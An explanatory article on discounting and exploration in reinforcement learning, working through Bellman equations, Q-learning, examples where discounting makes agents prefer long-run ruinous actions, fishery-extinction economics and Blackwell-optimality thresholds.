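# Discounting and Exploration Noise in Reinforcement Learning: Why Agents Can Choose Actions That Are Bad in the Long Run

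## What is a discounted reward, and what is exploration?

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns how to act from numerical rewards. At each step, the agent takes an action in its current state, receives a reward and moves to a new state. Nobody tells it which action would have been right. Almost every such system uses discounting, which means the agent counts later rewards for less than earlier ones, and exploration, which means it takes some actions at random to find out what they lead to.

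A warehouse robot that carries parcels can illustrate most of the definitions. It has two states, working and broken. While working, it can either take care or hurry at each step. Taking care delivers one parcel (reward 1) and never does any damage, while hurrying delivers two (reward 2) but breaks the robot with probability 0.1. A broken robot stays broken and earns 0 on every later step. This is a Markov decision process, the standard model in reinforcement learning. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, and, for each action in each state, an expected reward and a probability for every possible next state. Those rewards and probabilities depend only on the present state and action.

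A policy is the rule, possibly random, by which the agent picks an action in each state. "Always take care" and "toss a coin" are both policies. The return is the sum of rewards from a given step onwards. The agent's task is to find the policy with the highest expected return, so which policy is best can depend on how the rewards are added up.

If a technician resets the robot every morning, the work falls into separate runs, so the task is episodic and a plain sum of rewards works. If the robot works on without end, the task is continuing, and a plain sum can no longer rank robots by their rewards. A careful robot collects 1 + 1 + 1 + …, which is infinite, but the total for a robot that delivers one parcel every hundred steps is infinite too. One solution is the average reward, which divides the reward of the first T steps by T and lets T grow without limit, so that early and late steps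 count equally. The careful robot's average is 1. The hurrying robot's average is 0, because it eventually breaks and earns nothing more, so its finite total is divided by an ever larger T. Discounting is the more common solution.

### The discounted return

Let r₀ be the reward for the present action, r₁ the reward one step later, and so on. The discounted return is

G₀ = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

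where γ, the discount factor, is a number from 0 to 1. A reward t steps ahead counts for γ to the power t of its face value. With γ = 0 only the present reward matters, and with γ = 1 the formula is the plain sum again.

For any γ below 1, the weights 1 + γ + γ² + … add up to 1/(1−γ). An endless stream of rewards of 1 therefore has the same discounted return as 1/(1−γ) undiscounted steps with the same reward. People call this number the effective horizon and use it as a rough measure of how many steps ahead still matter. At the usual settings, some 63 to 65 per cent of the total weight lies within the horizon, and the rest is spread over later steps in decreasing amounts. *Examining average and discounted reward optimality criteria in reinforcement learning* (Dewanto and Gallagher, 2021) gives a bound that leads to a stricter measure. If no reward exceeds r_max in size, cutting the sum off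 after τ steps changes it by at most γ^τ · r_max/(1−γ). This bound can be used to work out how many steps hold 99 per cent of the weight.

| γ | Effective horizon (steps) | Half-life of a reward's weight (steps) | Steps holding 99% of the weight | Weight of a reward 1,000 steps ahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10 | 6.6 | 44 | 2 × 10⁻⁴⁶ |
| 0.99 | 100 | 69 | 459 | 4.3 × 10⁻⁵ |
| 0.999 | 1,000 | 693 | 4,603 | 0.37 |

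These three values of γ are close together, but their effects are very different. To cancel a gain of 1 now, a loss 1,000 steps ahead must be a little under 3 at γ = 0.999, about 23,000 at γ = 0.99, and more than 10⁴⁵ at γ = 0.9. Discounting applies per step, so the effective horizon in real time depends on how often the agent acts. At γ = 0.99 the horizon is about 100 steps, which is two seconds for a controller that acts fifty times a second and about three months for one that acts once a day.

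### The Bellman equation

The discounted return has a convenient property. Take γ out of every term after the first and what remains in the bracket is the return from the next step:

G₀ = r₀ + γ(r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …) = r₀ + γG₁

Now take expectations. The value function V(s) is the expected return from state s under a given policy. Write R(s,a) for the expected reward of action a in state s, and P(s′|s,a) for the probability that it leads to state s′. For a policy that always takes action a in state s, the line above turns into

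V(s) = R(s,a) + γ Σ P(s′|s,a) V(s′)

with the sum running over all next states s′. This is the Bellman equation: the value of a state equals the reward expected now plus the discounted value of wherever the agent goes next. (If the policy is random, one averages the right-hand side over its actions.) For the best possible policy, the action has to be the one that makes the right-hand side largest:

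V*(s) = maxₐ [ R(s,a) + γ Σ P(s′|s,a) V*(s′) ]

In the robot example, suppose γ = 0.9 and a broken robot has value 0. If a working robot always takes care, its value is V = 1 + 0.9V, so V = 10. If it always hurries, it collects 2 and keeps working with probability 0.9, so V = 2 + 0.9 × 0.9 × V, which gives V = 2/0.19, or about 10.53. Hurrying has a slightly higher value, so an agent that solves this problem without error will hurry, and the robot will last ten steps on average.

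### Learning the values by trial

Solving the Bellman equation directly requires the probabilities, and a learning agent starts without them. Royal Holloway, the University of London college, traces the best-known way round this to Christopher Watkins's PhD thesis, *Learning from Delayed Rewards*, which proposed an algorithm that learns good control with no model of the probabilities or the expected rewards. The algorithm is Q-learning. It keeps a table of numbers Q(s,a), each an estimate of the return from taking action a in state s and acting as well as possible afterwards. After every step it changes one entry:

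Q(s,a) ← (1−α) Q(s,a) + α [ r + γ max_b Q(s′,b) ]

Here s is the state the agent was in, a the action it took, r the reward it received and s′ the state it reached. The term max_b Q(s′,b) is the highest table entry for any action b available in s′, and it estimates the value of continuing from s′. The factor γ discounts this estimate by one step. The learning rate α, between 0 and 1, sets how much of the old estimate is replaced by the new evidence in the square brackets.

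Suppose both entries for the working robot are 10, with γ = 0.9 and α = 0.1. The robot hurries, earns 2 and doesn't break. The bracketed term is 2 + 0.9 × 10 = 11, so the entry for hurrying rises to 10.1. On the next try it hurries and breaks, so the bracketed term is only 2 and the entry drops to 9.29. Over many tries these changes average out to the true value, provided that α shrinks in the right way.

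*Q-Learning* (Watkins and Dayan, 1992) proves that the whole table of estimated values converges to the optimal values with probability 1 if the rewards are bounded and, for every state and action, the learning rates add up to infinity while their squares have a finite sum. This condition on the rates lets the estimates move as far as they need to and still settle down. According to the paper, the most important condition is that the agent tries every action in every state infinitely often. The paper concedes that this may seem strong, but says that with random rewards and transitions, no method could guarantee an optimal policy under a weaker condition. The proof also assumes a table with a separate entry for each state and action. Modern systems replace the table with a neural network, and the textbook *Reinforcement Learning* (Bista, 2026) warns that assuming the guarantee still applies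 is a practical pitfall.

### Why discount at all?

The simplest reason to discount is to keep the sum of rewards finite. If no reward is larger than r_max, no discounted return can exceed r_max/(1−γ), so we can compare the returns of any two policies in a continuing task. Episodic tasks don't need discounting for this. Watkins and Dayan extend their result to γ = 1 when the agent is certain to reach an absorbing goal state, which it never leaves, because the return is then finite without discounting.

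Discounting also makes the algorithms converge. When we put two different guesses at the value function through the right-hand side of the Bellman equation, the rewards are the same for both and the guesses enter only through the term multiplied by γ, so the largest gap between them shrinks by at least a factor of γ. With enough repetition, every starting guess converges to the same answer. Without γ this argument fails, and Dewanto and Gallagher point out that the corresponding iteration for average reward is not guaranteed to converge. Average-reward methods also require knowledge or assumptions about how the states connect. For example, the careful robot has an average reward of 1 if it starts out working and 0 if it starts out broken, so a method that assumes a single average for the whole task will go wrong, while the discounted theory still holds.

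Lower variance matters more in day-to-day practice. An agent estimates returns from sampled runs, and each further step adds randomness. Giving distant steps less weight reduces the variance of the estimates but adds bias, because the agent is now estimating a slightly different quantity. As 1/(1−γ) grows, the bias falls and the variance rises.

The next reason for discounting is that the task may end early. Suppose that at every step something outside the agent's control, such as a power cut, ends the task with probability 1−γ. A reward t steps ahead then arrives only if the task survives that long, which has probability γ^t, so the expected undiscounted sum of rewards equals the discounted return. This equivalence requires the chance of ending to be the same in every state and after every action, and Dewanto and Gallagher warn that a constant γ may misrepresent tasks where it isn't. The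 robot's risk of breaking, for example, depends on whether it hurries, so that risk belongs in the transition probabilities and not in γ.

Finally, early reward may really be worth more. Money received now can earn interest, and a discount factor of γ corresponds to an interest rate of (1−γ)/γ per step, about 1 per cent at γ = 0.99. Inflation also makes later money worth less, and some people prefer to have things sooner.

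### Part of the goal, or a setting of the algorithm

These reasons are of two kinds, and much of the later argument about discounting depends on the difference. A constant chance of shutdown and a real preference for early reward are facts about the task. If they hold, γ belongs in the statement of the goal, and a policy that maximises the discounted return does what its designer wants. A finite sum, convergence and low variance are conveniences of the method. Dewanto and Gallagher call discounting for these reasons artificial, meaning that γ is part of the algorithm and does not describe the task.

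A discount factor has the same effect on the best policy whether people choose it because they care less about later rewards or because it makes training easier. If a firm wants parcels delivered year after year and sets γ = 0.9 because training goes smoothly at that value, it still values parcels delivered a thousand steps from now. But the best policy under its algorithm is the same as if it had decided those parcels were worthless.

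When the discount is artificial, the fair way to test a policy is without discounting, which in continuing tasks usually means measuring its average reward. A policy's discounted value multiplied by 1−γ approaches its average reward as γ approaches 1. A policy that is optimal for every γ close enough to 1 is called Blackwell-optimal. At γ = 0.9, the robot's discounted values multiplied by 1−γ are 1.05 for hurrying and 1.00 for taking care, while the average rewards are 0 and 1. Average reward can't be used to compare policies in an episodic task modeled as a process that earns zero forever after the episode ends, because every policy then averages zero.

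### Why the agent has to explore

An agent updates its estimate of an action's value only when it takes that action, so an agent that always takes the action it currently rates best may never learn that another is better. Suppose the robot's table starts at zero for both actions, with γ = 0.99, and a technician repairs the robot after each breakdown so that it can keep learning. By chance, the robot hurries first. The reward of 2 raises the entry for hurrying above zero, and the entry never falls back to zero because no reward in this task is negative. The entry for taking care stays at zero because the robot never takes care. The robot therefore keeps hurrying, however long it trains. It correctly learns that hurrying is worth about 18, but never learns that taking care is worth 100.

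Exploration means deliberately taking an action other than the one with the highest estimate, in order to learn. Designers usually add exploration noise for this purpose, which is randomness in the agent's actions or parameters. A common method is to have the agent pick a random action on a small fraction of steps, such as one in ten. This meets Watkins and Dayan's condition as long as the agent keeps returning to every state.

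Singh et al. distinguish two types of algorithm by whether the learned values include the effects of exploration noise. An on-policy algorithm updates its values strictly from the experience of the policy that the agent is executing, including its random actions. An off-policy algorithm may update them using actions that the agent did not take. Q-learning is off-policy because its update uses max_b Q(s′,b), the value of the best next action, even when the agent then acts randomly. Sarsa, its on-policy counterpart, replaces the maximum with the value of the action actually taken next. Singh et al. note that off-policy methods, unlike on-policy ones, can therefore separate exploration from control, at least conceptually.

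The gap is large for the robot. Suppose γ = 0.99 and the robot takes care, except on one step in ten, when it picks between its two actions at random. It therefore hurries on one step in twenty. Q-learning still puts the value of the working state at 100, which is correct for a robot that has stopped exploring. An on-policy method learns a value of about 70, which is correct for the policy the robot is actually following, including the occasional breakages.

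## When does discounting make an agent choose what is worse in the long run?

In the same task, the warehouse robot hurries at γ = 0.9 and takes care at γ = 0.99. At γ = 0.9, hurrying is a reckless action, meaning one that has the highest discounted value but lowers the long-run average reward or leads to permanent loss. The robot's case involves a risk of breaking, but a delay alone can lead an agent to make the same mistake, even when outcomes are certain.

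### A small reward now or a larger one later

*Discounted Reinforcement Learning Is Not an Optimization Problem* (Naik, Shariff and colleagues, 2019) describes a continuing task in which the agent has a choice in only one state. Going left earns +1 immediately, and going right earns +2 after five time steps. Suppose that both routes take five steps to return to that state, and that the +2 arrives on the fifth.

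Since both branches take equally long, it's enough to compare one trip round each. Going left is worth 1. The +2 comes four steps after the reward for going left would have come, so going right is worth 2γ⁴. The two are equal when γ⁴ = 1/2, which gives γ ≈ 0.841. Below that value the agent goes left for ever and averages 0.2 per step, and above it the agent goes right and averages 0.4. (If the delay counts as five full steps, the weight is γ⁵ and the switch comes at about 0.871.)

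At γ = 0.8 the effective horizon is five steps, so the +2 lies inside it. The agent still goes left, because the discounted value of the +2 is only 2 × 0.8⁴ ≈ 0.82. Even rewards well inside the horizon lose a good part of their weight.

Repeating the choice does not correct this, even though the agent would earn twice as much by going right every time. Going right does score higher if we average a policy's discounted state values, weighting each state by how often the policy visits it. Xu, Xie and colleagues (2021), in *Optimizing the Long-Term Average Reward for Continuing MDPs*, derive that this weighted average equals the policy's average reward divided by 1−γ. At γ = 0.8 it is 1 for always going left and 2 for always going right, and the ratio is the same at any other γ.

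But the agent chooses by comparing the values of the two actions in the state where it has the choice, 1.49 for left and 1.22 for right, rather than by that average. The most valuable states on the right-hand branch are the ones just before the +2, and the agent can only reach them by first taking the action with the lower value. Naik and colleagues point out that Q-learning and Sarsa both choose in this way. They argue that for such algorithms, changing γ changes the problem to be solved, not just how well training goes.

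### A catastrophe that comes later

In the two-choice problem the agent only misses out on a larger reward, but the next two examples involve permanent loss. Both use simple arithmetic on invented tasks and are not results from the literature.

Suppose an agent makes a single choice that it can't take back. The careful option pays 1 per step for ever. The ruinous option pays 2 per step for K steps, then costs L once and pays nothing more. The discounted values are

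careful: 1/(1−γ)

ruinous: 2(1−γ^K)/(1−γ) − γ^K · L

The first term for the ruinous option is the value of earning 2 per step for ever, less the part that would have come from step K onwards. Multiply both values by 1−γ, and the ruinous option comes out ahead when 2 − 2γ^K − (1−γ)γ^K · L is greater than 1. This rearranges to

γ^K (2 + (1−γ)L) < 1

The 2 in the bracket is the reward that stops, and (1−γ)L is the one-off loss. The factor γ^K multiplies both, and it shrinks exponentially as the disaster moves further into the future.

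With a penalty of L = 1,000 after K = 100 steps, the agent's choice switches at γ ≈ 0.9644, an effective horizon of 28 steps. At this γ, the penalty is discounted to about 27. The size of the penalty has little effect on the threshold, which is 0.9931 if the reward simply stops with no penalty and about 0.890 if the penalty is a million.

The same condition can be solved for the cost. To deter the agent, L must be greater than (γ^−K − 2)/(1−γ).

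| Steps until the disaster (K) | Cost needed at γ = 0.9 | Cost needed at γ = 0.99 | Cost needed at γ = 0.999 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 8.7 | 0 | 0 |
| 100 | 376,000 | 73 | 0 |
| 1,000 | 5.7 × 10⁴⁶ | 2.3 million | 720 |

A zero means that losing future reward is enough to deter the agent, with no added penalty. When the disaster is one effective horizon away, the penalty needed to deter the agent is a little less than the careful option's total reward over that horizon. At ten horizons, it is more than 20,000 times that total. An agent with γ = 0.99 will take one extra unit of reward per step for a thousand steps, even if it then incurs a penalty of two million and never receives reward again.

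For any γ below 1 and any finite penalty, a long enough delay before the penalty gives the ruinous option the higher discounted return. *Average Reward Adjusted Discounted Reinforcement Learning* (2020) credits Schwartz with the general result that discounted learning can miss the optimal policy however close γ is to 1.

Discounting can make an agent choose what is worse in the long run when its early actions commit it to a harm that comes much later. If the agent could switch from the ruinous option to the careful one just before the disaster, it would plan to do so from the start and collect the extra reward without harm.

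### A small risk at every step

Now suppose that the risky option brings ruin at an unpredictable time. The careful option again pays 1 per step for ever. The risky option pays 1 + b, and at every step it has a probability h of ruin, after which the agent earns nothing. Its value satisfies V = 1 + b + γ(1−h)V, so

V = (1 + b)/(1 − γ(1−h))

This is greater than 1/(1−γ) when

b > h · γ/(1−γ)

The right-hand side is the expected loss from taking the risk. It is the chance of ruin multiplied by the discounted value of all the rewards the agent would get by acting carefully from the next step onwards, which ruin would take away. For a 10 per cent rise in reward (b = 0.1) and a 1-in-1,000 chance of ruin (h = 0.001), the agent accepts the risk if γ/(1−γ) is below 100, which means γ is below about 0.9901. The robot from the first section has b = 1 and h = 0.1, so it switches from hurrying to taking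 care at γ = 10/11, or about 0.909.

The common setting γ = 0.99 is just below the threshold of 0.9901, and it gives the risky option a value of 100.09 and the careful one a value of 100. The agent therefore chooses the risky option, which is certain to ruin it eventually, for a gain of less than 0.1%. The agent then lasts 1,000 steps on average and has about a 1 in 22,000 chance of still working after 10,000 steps.

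A penalty for ruin works much better in this case than it does against a delayed catastrophe. At γ = 0.9 the agent accepts the same offer, but a one-off penalty of a little over 101, applied on the step after the breakdown, is enough to change its choice. For a disaster that is certain to happen a hundred steps later, the penalty has to be 376,000 at the same γ. When the agent risks a breakdown, it discounts the penalty by only one step. It undervalues the long future that the breakdown destroys, but a moderate penalty can make up for this.

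### No mistake by the agent's own measure

None of these agents has miscalculated. In the delayed catastrophe with K = 100, L = 1,000 and γ = 0.95, the ruinous option has a value of 33.8 at the start and the careful one a value of 20. Ten steps before the disaster, the agent's position will have a value of −583. A perfectly trained agent's value function includes that figure from the start, but the figure then has a weight of only about 0.01 because it lies 90 steps ahead.

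Better training therefore doesn't help. More data or a larger network can bring the agent closer to the policy that is best for its γ, but at γ = 0.95 that policy is the ruinous one. An agent that learns badly may by luck do better in the long run.

Discounting leads to a bad choice when the discounted return the agent maximizes differs from what the designer wants. If a power cut really does end the task with probability 0.05 at every step, the agent has only about a 0.6 per cent chance of running long enough to reach the disaster, so the ruinous option is the right choice for the designer too. But if the designer picked a discount factor of 0.95 only for convenience, the agent still chooses the ruinous option even though it is certain to end in disaster.

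Ordinary tests may not reveal this. In a trial of fewer than 100 steps, the ruinous option earns exactly twice as much as the careful one, and its discounted return is also higher. A designer who looks only at these numbers will see an improvement. But the discount factor isn't the only possible cause of destructive behavior. A reward that leaves out something the designer cares about can lead to extreme actions at any γ.

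### Playing safe or gambling near ruin

So far the agent has either made one choice or faced the same risk at every step. *Prospect-Theory Behavior from Bellman Optimality in MDPs with Catastrophic States* (Chen, 2026) studies agents that can move towards ruin or away from it. The state is a single number, like a firm's cash reserve. If it falls to zero or below, the agent enters a catastrophic state that it can never leave. At each step the agent chooses between a safe action, which changes the reserve by a fixed amount, and a risky one, which raises it with probability p and lowers it otherwise. The reward is the change in the reserve, and the catastrophic state has a fixed value of zero or less. The agent is risk-neutral, meaning that it maximises the expected discounted return with no built-in preference for or against risk.

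In the case Chen calls growth, both actions raise the reserve on average, and the risky one raises it more. In the main example, the safe action adds 1, while the risky action adds 24 with probability 0.65 and otherwise takes away 30, for an average of +5.1. The discount factor is 0.95, and catastrophe has a value of −100. An agent that compared only the next reward would always gamble. The optimal agent plays safe in all 30 states where a single loss would cause catastrophe and starts to gamble once it can survive a loss, so it never reaches catastrophe.

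Discounting must be very heavy to undo this caution. A rough calculation with the same numbers suggests that γ would have to fall to about 0.12 before the agent gambled at the very edge. The catastrophe is one step away there and carries its own penalty, so the agent hardly discounts it.

In decline, both actions lower the reserve on average, and the risky one lowers it more. In Chen's example, the safe action loses 16, while the risky one gains 30 with probability 0.4 and otherwise loses 50, an average of −18. Catastrophe has a value of −100,000, and every policy eventually reaches it. The agent takes the safe action when it is far from catastrophe. In the 16 states nearest to catastrophe, it takes the risky action, because the safe one would lead to catastrophe on the next step and the risky one could delay it. The agent took the risky action in the states nearest to catastrophe in all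 69 decline configurations that Chen solved.

Discounting is what makes the extra time valuable. Suppose the reserve is 10. If the agent plays safe, ruin comes on the next step and costs 95,000 in discounted terms. If it gambles and wins, the reserve rises to 40, and even if it then plays safe throughout, ruin comes only on the fourth step and costs about 81,500. A 40 per cent chance of saving some 13,500 is worth about 5,400, and the gamble's extra expected loss on the present step is only 2. Without discounting, the catastrophe would cost 100,000 whenever it came, so putting it off would save none of that cost. (The gamble is not reckless in the sense used above, since no policy avoids ruin.)

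Chen also compares how far a loss lowers the value function with how far a win raises it. Far from the edge in a growth regime, the ratio settles at a constant. When wins and losses are equal in size, that constant is 1/z, where z is the number between 0 and 1 that solves

γ(pz + (1−p)/z) = 1

For p = 0.65, the formula gives a ratio of 2.66 at γ = 0.85, 2.14 at γ = 0.95 and 1.92 at γ = 0.99, so heavier discounting makes the agent's values more sensitive to losses. Chen attributes this to timing, since a loss brings ruin within a step or two, while the benefit of a win builds up over many later steps and is therefore discounted more. In the delayed catastrophe, heavier discounting makes the agent less careful because the harm comes later.

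Avoiding risk when things are improving and seeking it when they are getting worse resembles a pattern in human decisions that Kahneman and Tversky described in prospect theory. Chen claims only that the pattern can be optimal for an agent with no special attitude to risk, not that this explains human behaviour. The evidence for this claim is good. Chen solved 495 configurations numerically, and a Q-learning agent learned values that correlated with the exact ones at 0.98 in growth and 1.00 in decline. But the model has one dimension, two actions and a single edge, and Chen leaves agents with neural networks to future work, so we don't yet know how often such behaviour occurs in larger systems.

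### Harvesting a species to extinction

Resource economists have argued about the same problem since the 1970s, with interest rates in place of discount factors. In the standard model of the 1950s, overfishing resulted from open access, where no one owner controls the stock. Munro and Sumaila (2015), in *On the Contributions of Colin Clark to Fisheries Economics*, recount that a 1962 study of Pacific halibut concluded that a single private owner would never fish a stock below the level that gives the largest sustainable catch, however high the owner's discount rate. But the mathematician Colin Clark demonstrated, in *Profit maximization and the extinction of animal species* (1973) and in an article in *Science* the same year, that a rational sole owner could, under special circumstances, deliberately drive a stock to the brink of extinction.

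The argument treats fish left in the sea as an investment. In the simplest model a stock of size x grows each year by

F(x) = rx(1 − x/G)

where r is the growth rate of a very small stock and G is the size the stock would reach without fishing. Leaving one more fish in the sea adds F′(x) = r(1 − 2x/G) to yearly growth. The owner compares this with the discount rate δ, the yearly return that money could earn elsewhere. If the cost of catching a fish doesn't depend on how many are left, the best stock size is the one at which F′(x) = δ. But F′(x) is never greater than r. If δ is greater than r, no stock size satisfies the equation, and the owner makes the most money by catching every fish, provided that even the last ones sell for more than they cost to catch.

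Clark's own condition is stricter. It requires a discount rate of more than twice r, and again that the last animals are profitable to take. The factor of two allows for a further benefit of leaving fish uncaught, since a denser stock is often cheaper to harvest. Clark's worked example was the blue whale. Struben's *Decision rules and assumptions in overexploitation of renewable resources* rebuilds that example with a maximum reproductive potential of about 10 per cent a year, which puts the threshold for extinction at a discount rate of about 20 per cent.

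That rate is high for a business but very low for reinforcement learning. It corresponds to a discount factor of about 0.82 per year, whereas an agent that acts once a day with γ = 0.99 has a discount factor of about 0.026 per year, or a discount rate of about 367 per cent. By Clark's condition, such an agent would wipe out any stock whose maximum growth rate is below about 180 per cent a year, as long as the last animals were worth catching.

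Clark's owner also has a justification that an agent usually lacks, because the owner can sell the whales and invest the proceeds at the discount rate, where they grow faster than the whales would have. An agent can't reinvest its rewards, so if its designer chose γ for convenience, the agent gives up later rewards without gaining anything the designer values.

Later work found that the most profitable plan can depend on the size of the initial stock as well as the discount rate. Clark's model assumes that the owner's net benefit rises in proportion to the catch. Cropper (1988), in *A Note on the Extinction of Renewable Resources*, assumes instead that each additional fish is worth less than the one before, and finds that a stock that starts out large can be worth preserving even at a high discount rate. At a low discount rate, extinction can still be the most profitable plan if the species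 has a minimum viable population, below which deaths outnumber births. This happens when the stock starts just above that minimum and some of the animals below it would still be profitable to take. Near the minimum, the stock grows so slowly that substantial profits lie very far in the future. Like K in the delayed catastrophe, a long enough wait makes the later income worth less than a quick profit now, even with mild discounting.

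Researchers dispute whether real fisheries meet the conditions for profitable extinction. Munro and Sumaila report that Grafton and colleagues, in a 2007 article in *Science*, claimed to have evidence that the most profitable stock is larger than the one giving the largest sustainable catch, and that extinction is no threat even at high discount rates. Clark and colleagues replied that the answer depends on how the catch responds to fishing effort E and stock size x. If the catch is proportional to E^α · x^β and α + β is greater than 1, extinction is never optimal at any discount rate. If the sum is 1 or less, some combination of prices, costs and discount rates makes extinction optimal. Grafton and colleagues discussed one fishery in their response, and they estimated its sum at exactly 1. Munro co-authored an influential 1975 paper with Clark, so this account comes from one side of the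 argument.

Struben objects that Clark's model assumes purely economic, highly rational owners, while real people change their perceptions and don't act purely rationally. This is a fair criticism of the model as a description of whalers, but it applies less to a reinforcement learning agent, whose training algorithm is designed to find the policy with the highest discounted return.

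## How close to 1 must the discount factor be?

Every example in the previous section had a threshold for γ. The warehouse robot stops hurrying once γ passes 10/11, and the agent facing a penalty of 1,000 after 100 steps becomes careful at about 0.9644. The statistician David Blackwell proved in 1962 that every task with finitely many states and actions has a threshold of this kind. The threshold depends on the task, and no single γ below 1 is high enough for all tasks. Blackwell's result is therefore consistent with Schwartz's result that discounted learning can miss the optimal policy however close γ is to 1.

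### Blackwell's theorem

By the theorem, any finite Markov decision process has at least one Blackwell-optimal policy, meaning one that is optimal for every γ above some threshold below 1. Grand-Clément and Petrik (2023), in *Reducing Blackwell and Average Optimality to Discounted MDPs*, outline a proof that needs little more than school algebra. The proof only has to compare policies that always take the same action in the same state, because at any γ at least one of these is optimal.

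For a fixed policy of this kind, the Bellman equation gives one linear equation for each state, so a task with n states has n equations in n unknown values. These equations contain γ only to the first power. Cramer's rule gives each unknown value as one determinant divided by another. Each determinant is a sum of products of the coefficients, so it is a polynomial in γ, and the value of a state is a ratio of two polynomials. For the working robot, the ratio is 1/(1−γ) if it takes care and 2/(1−0.9γ) if it hurries.

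Now subtract one policy's value from another's in the same state. The difference is again a ratio of polynomials. For the robot, taking care minus hurrying comes to

(1.1γ − 1) / ((1−γ)(1−0.9γ))

The denominator is never zero for γ below 1, so the difference between two policies' values in a given state can change sign only where the numerator is zero. The numerator is a polynomial, so it has finitely many roots unless it is zero everywhere. The two values therefore either agree at every γ or cross a finite number of times. For the robot's two policies, they cross once, at γ = 10/11.

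With a actions and n states there are aⁿ policies of this kind. That number may be huge, but it is finite, so the number of crossings over all pairs of policies and all states is finite too, and there is a largest crossing below 1. Between that crossing and 1, the order of any two policies stays the same in every state. A policy that is optimal at one discount factor in this range is therefore optimal at all of them, which makes it Blackwell-optimal.

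The argument fails if the number of states is infinite, because the crossings can then get arbitrarily close to 1. Suppose one task contained a version of the delayed catastrophe for every possible delay K. The threshold approaches 1 as K grows, so no γ below 1 would make the agent avoid the catastrophe in every version.

### Why the policy also maximises average reward

When γ is above the last crossing, a Blackwell-optimal policy has at least as high a discounted value as any other policy. Multiplying both values by 1−γ doesn't change which is larger, and the products approach the two policies' average rewards as γ approaches 1. The Blackwell-optimal policy's average reward is therefore at least as high as any other policy's.

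The converse fails because two different values can have the same limit. Dewanto and Gallagher set out an expansion, originally Blackwell's, that makes this visible:

V(s) = g/(1−γ) + b(s) + e(γ)

Here g is the policy's average reward from state s, and e(γ) is a remainder that vanishes as γ approaches 1. The bias, b(s), is the total amount by which the policy's rewards exceed that average, summed over an unlimited run. As γ approaches 1, the first term grows without limit, so a policy with a higher average eventually has the higher value, whatever its bias. If two policies have equal averages, the one with the larger bias has the higher value once γ is close enough to 1. If their biases are also equal, the remainder determines which value is higher.

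The average-reward criterion depends only on g. Dewanto and Gallagher give a three-state example in which two routes each collect a total reward of 2 and then stay forever in a state with zero reward. Both routes have an average reward of 0 and the same bias, but only the route that collects its reward sooner is Blackwell-optimal.

### The Blackwell discount factor

Grand-Clément and Petrik define the Blackwell discount factor as the lowest value above which the optimal policies are exactly the Blackwell-optimal ones. Any policy that is optimal at a higher γ is therefore Blackwell-optimal. Earlier researchers often used a weaker threshold, above which one particular Blackwell-optimal policy stays optimal, and assumed it gave the same guarantee.

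Grand-Clément and Petrik show with a small example that it doesn't. An agent makes one choice, and after a few steps all rewards stop. Action A pays 1 at once. Action B pays nothing at first, then 6, then −8. Action C pays nothing at first, then 8/3, then −16/9. The discounted values are

A: 1

B: 6γ − 8γ²

C: (8/3)γ − (16/9)γ²

Action A is optimal up to γ = 1/4, B is better between 1/4 and 1/2, and A is optimal again from 1/2 onwards. But at exactly 3/4, C ties with A at a value of 1, so an algorithm that returns any optimal policy could return C, which is not Blackwell-optimal. The Blackwell discount factor is therefore 3/4, higher than the older threshold of 1/2 for A.

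Two different value curves meet only finitely often, so the two thresholds can disagree only about ties at isolated values of γ, which an agent is unlikely to land on. In practice, it matters more that a higher discount factor can make the choice worse, as action B shows. The agent picks the Blackwell-optimal action at γ = 0.2 but not at γ = 0.4. Grand-Clément and Petrik prove that, in a task with enough states, two policies can change places any number of times, at any discount factors we choose. A designer who raises γ in stages therefore can't conclude that it has passed the threshold just because the policy stops changing.

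### How long the horizon may have to be

The number of states alone does not limit how close to 1 the Blackwell discount factor can be. The robot has only two states, but its threshold would be far closer to 1 if hurrying broke it with a probability of one in a billion. The usual assumption is that the rewards are whole numbers between −W and W and every transition probability is a fraction with denominator M.

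Under this kind of assumption, the crossings are roots of polynomials with whole-number coefficients. Grand-Clément and Petrik show that γ = 1 is also a root of these polynomials, and apply a theorem from number theory that gives a minimum distance between two roots, based on the polynomial's degree and the size of its coefficients. The bound holds for every finite task with such rewards and probabilities, but it is very loose.

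Allamigeon, Gaubert and colleagues (2026), in *Sharper Bounds on the Thresholds for Sensitive and Blackwell Optimality*, improve it in two ways. They compare only policies that differ in a single state, which roughly halves the degree of the polynomials. They also replace γ with the interest rate ρ = (1−γ)/γ, so that the effective horizon is 1 + 1/ρ and a threshold close to 1 becomes a root close to 0. Roots close to 0 are easy to rule out. If the largest coefficient has size H and ρ is below 1/(2H), the lowest non-zero term outweighs all the later terms together, so the polynomial can't be zero. This gives

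1/ρ ≤ 4W · M^(n−1) · C(n+1, ⌊(n+1)/2⌋)

at the threshold. The last factor is a binomial coefficient, which is always below 2^(n+1).

For a task with six states, rewards of −1, 0 or 1, and probabilities that are multiples of 0.1, the new bound gives a horizon of about 14 million steps, while Grand-Clément and Petrik's formula gives more than 10²⁰⁰. Grand-Clément and Petrik present their result as the first reduction of average reward to discounting that needs no assumptions about how the states connect. However, Allamigeon and colleagues credit Andersson and Miltersen with an earlier bound, from 2009, for two-player games, which include single-agent tasks as a special case.

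An upper bound may be much higher than any real task requires, so we also need examples of tasks that require long horizons. The simplest reason a task requires one is that a better reward is far away. *Issues Concerning the Realizability of Blackwell Optimal Policies in Reinforcement Learning* (Denis, 2019) describes an agent that can stay where it is and earn a small reward ε per step, or walk H steps without reward to a place that pays 1 per step. Staying is worth ε/(1−γ) and walking is worth γ^H/(1−γ), so the agent stays whenever γ is below ε^(1/H). With ε = 0.01 and H = 1,000, the threshold is about 0.9954, a horizon of 218 steps. If the small reward is 0.9, the horizon has to be about 9,500 steps, because the agent gains less from each step after it arrives. In general, if the two places pay W−1 and W, the necessary horizon is about W times the distance.

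Random transitions can require a discount factor much closer to 1. A hard example from Allamigeon and colleagues can be read as a machine with a safe setting that gives a reward of 0 and a fast setting that gives a reward of 1. (Their version has an agent that minimises costs, which reverses the roles of the settings but leaves the threshold unchanged.) Each use of the fast setting has a 1 in 10 chance of causing a fault. After each fault there is a 1 in 10 chance of another, and otherwise the machine resets. Five faults in a row ruin the machine, and the reward is then -1 on every step for ever.

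This task has six states. The fast setting is certain to lead to ruin eventually and has an average reward of −1, but each use has only a 1 in 100,000 chance of starting the fatal sequence. The agent therefore prefers the fast setting unless its effective horizon is longer than about 100,000 steps. Each additional fault in the sequence adds one state and multiplies the required horizon by ten. With eleven states, the required horizon is about 10 billion steps, or more than six years for a controller that acts fifty times a second.

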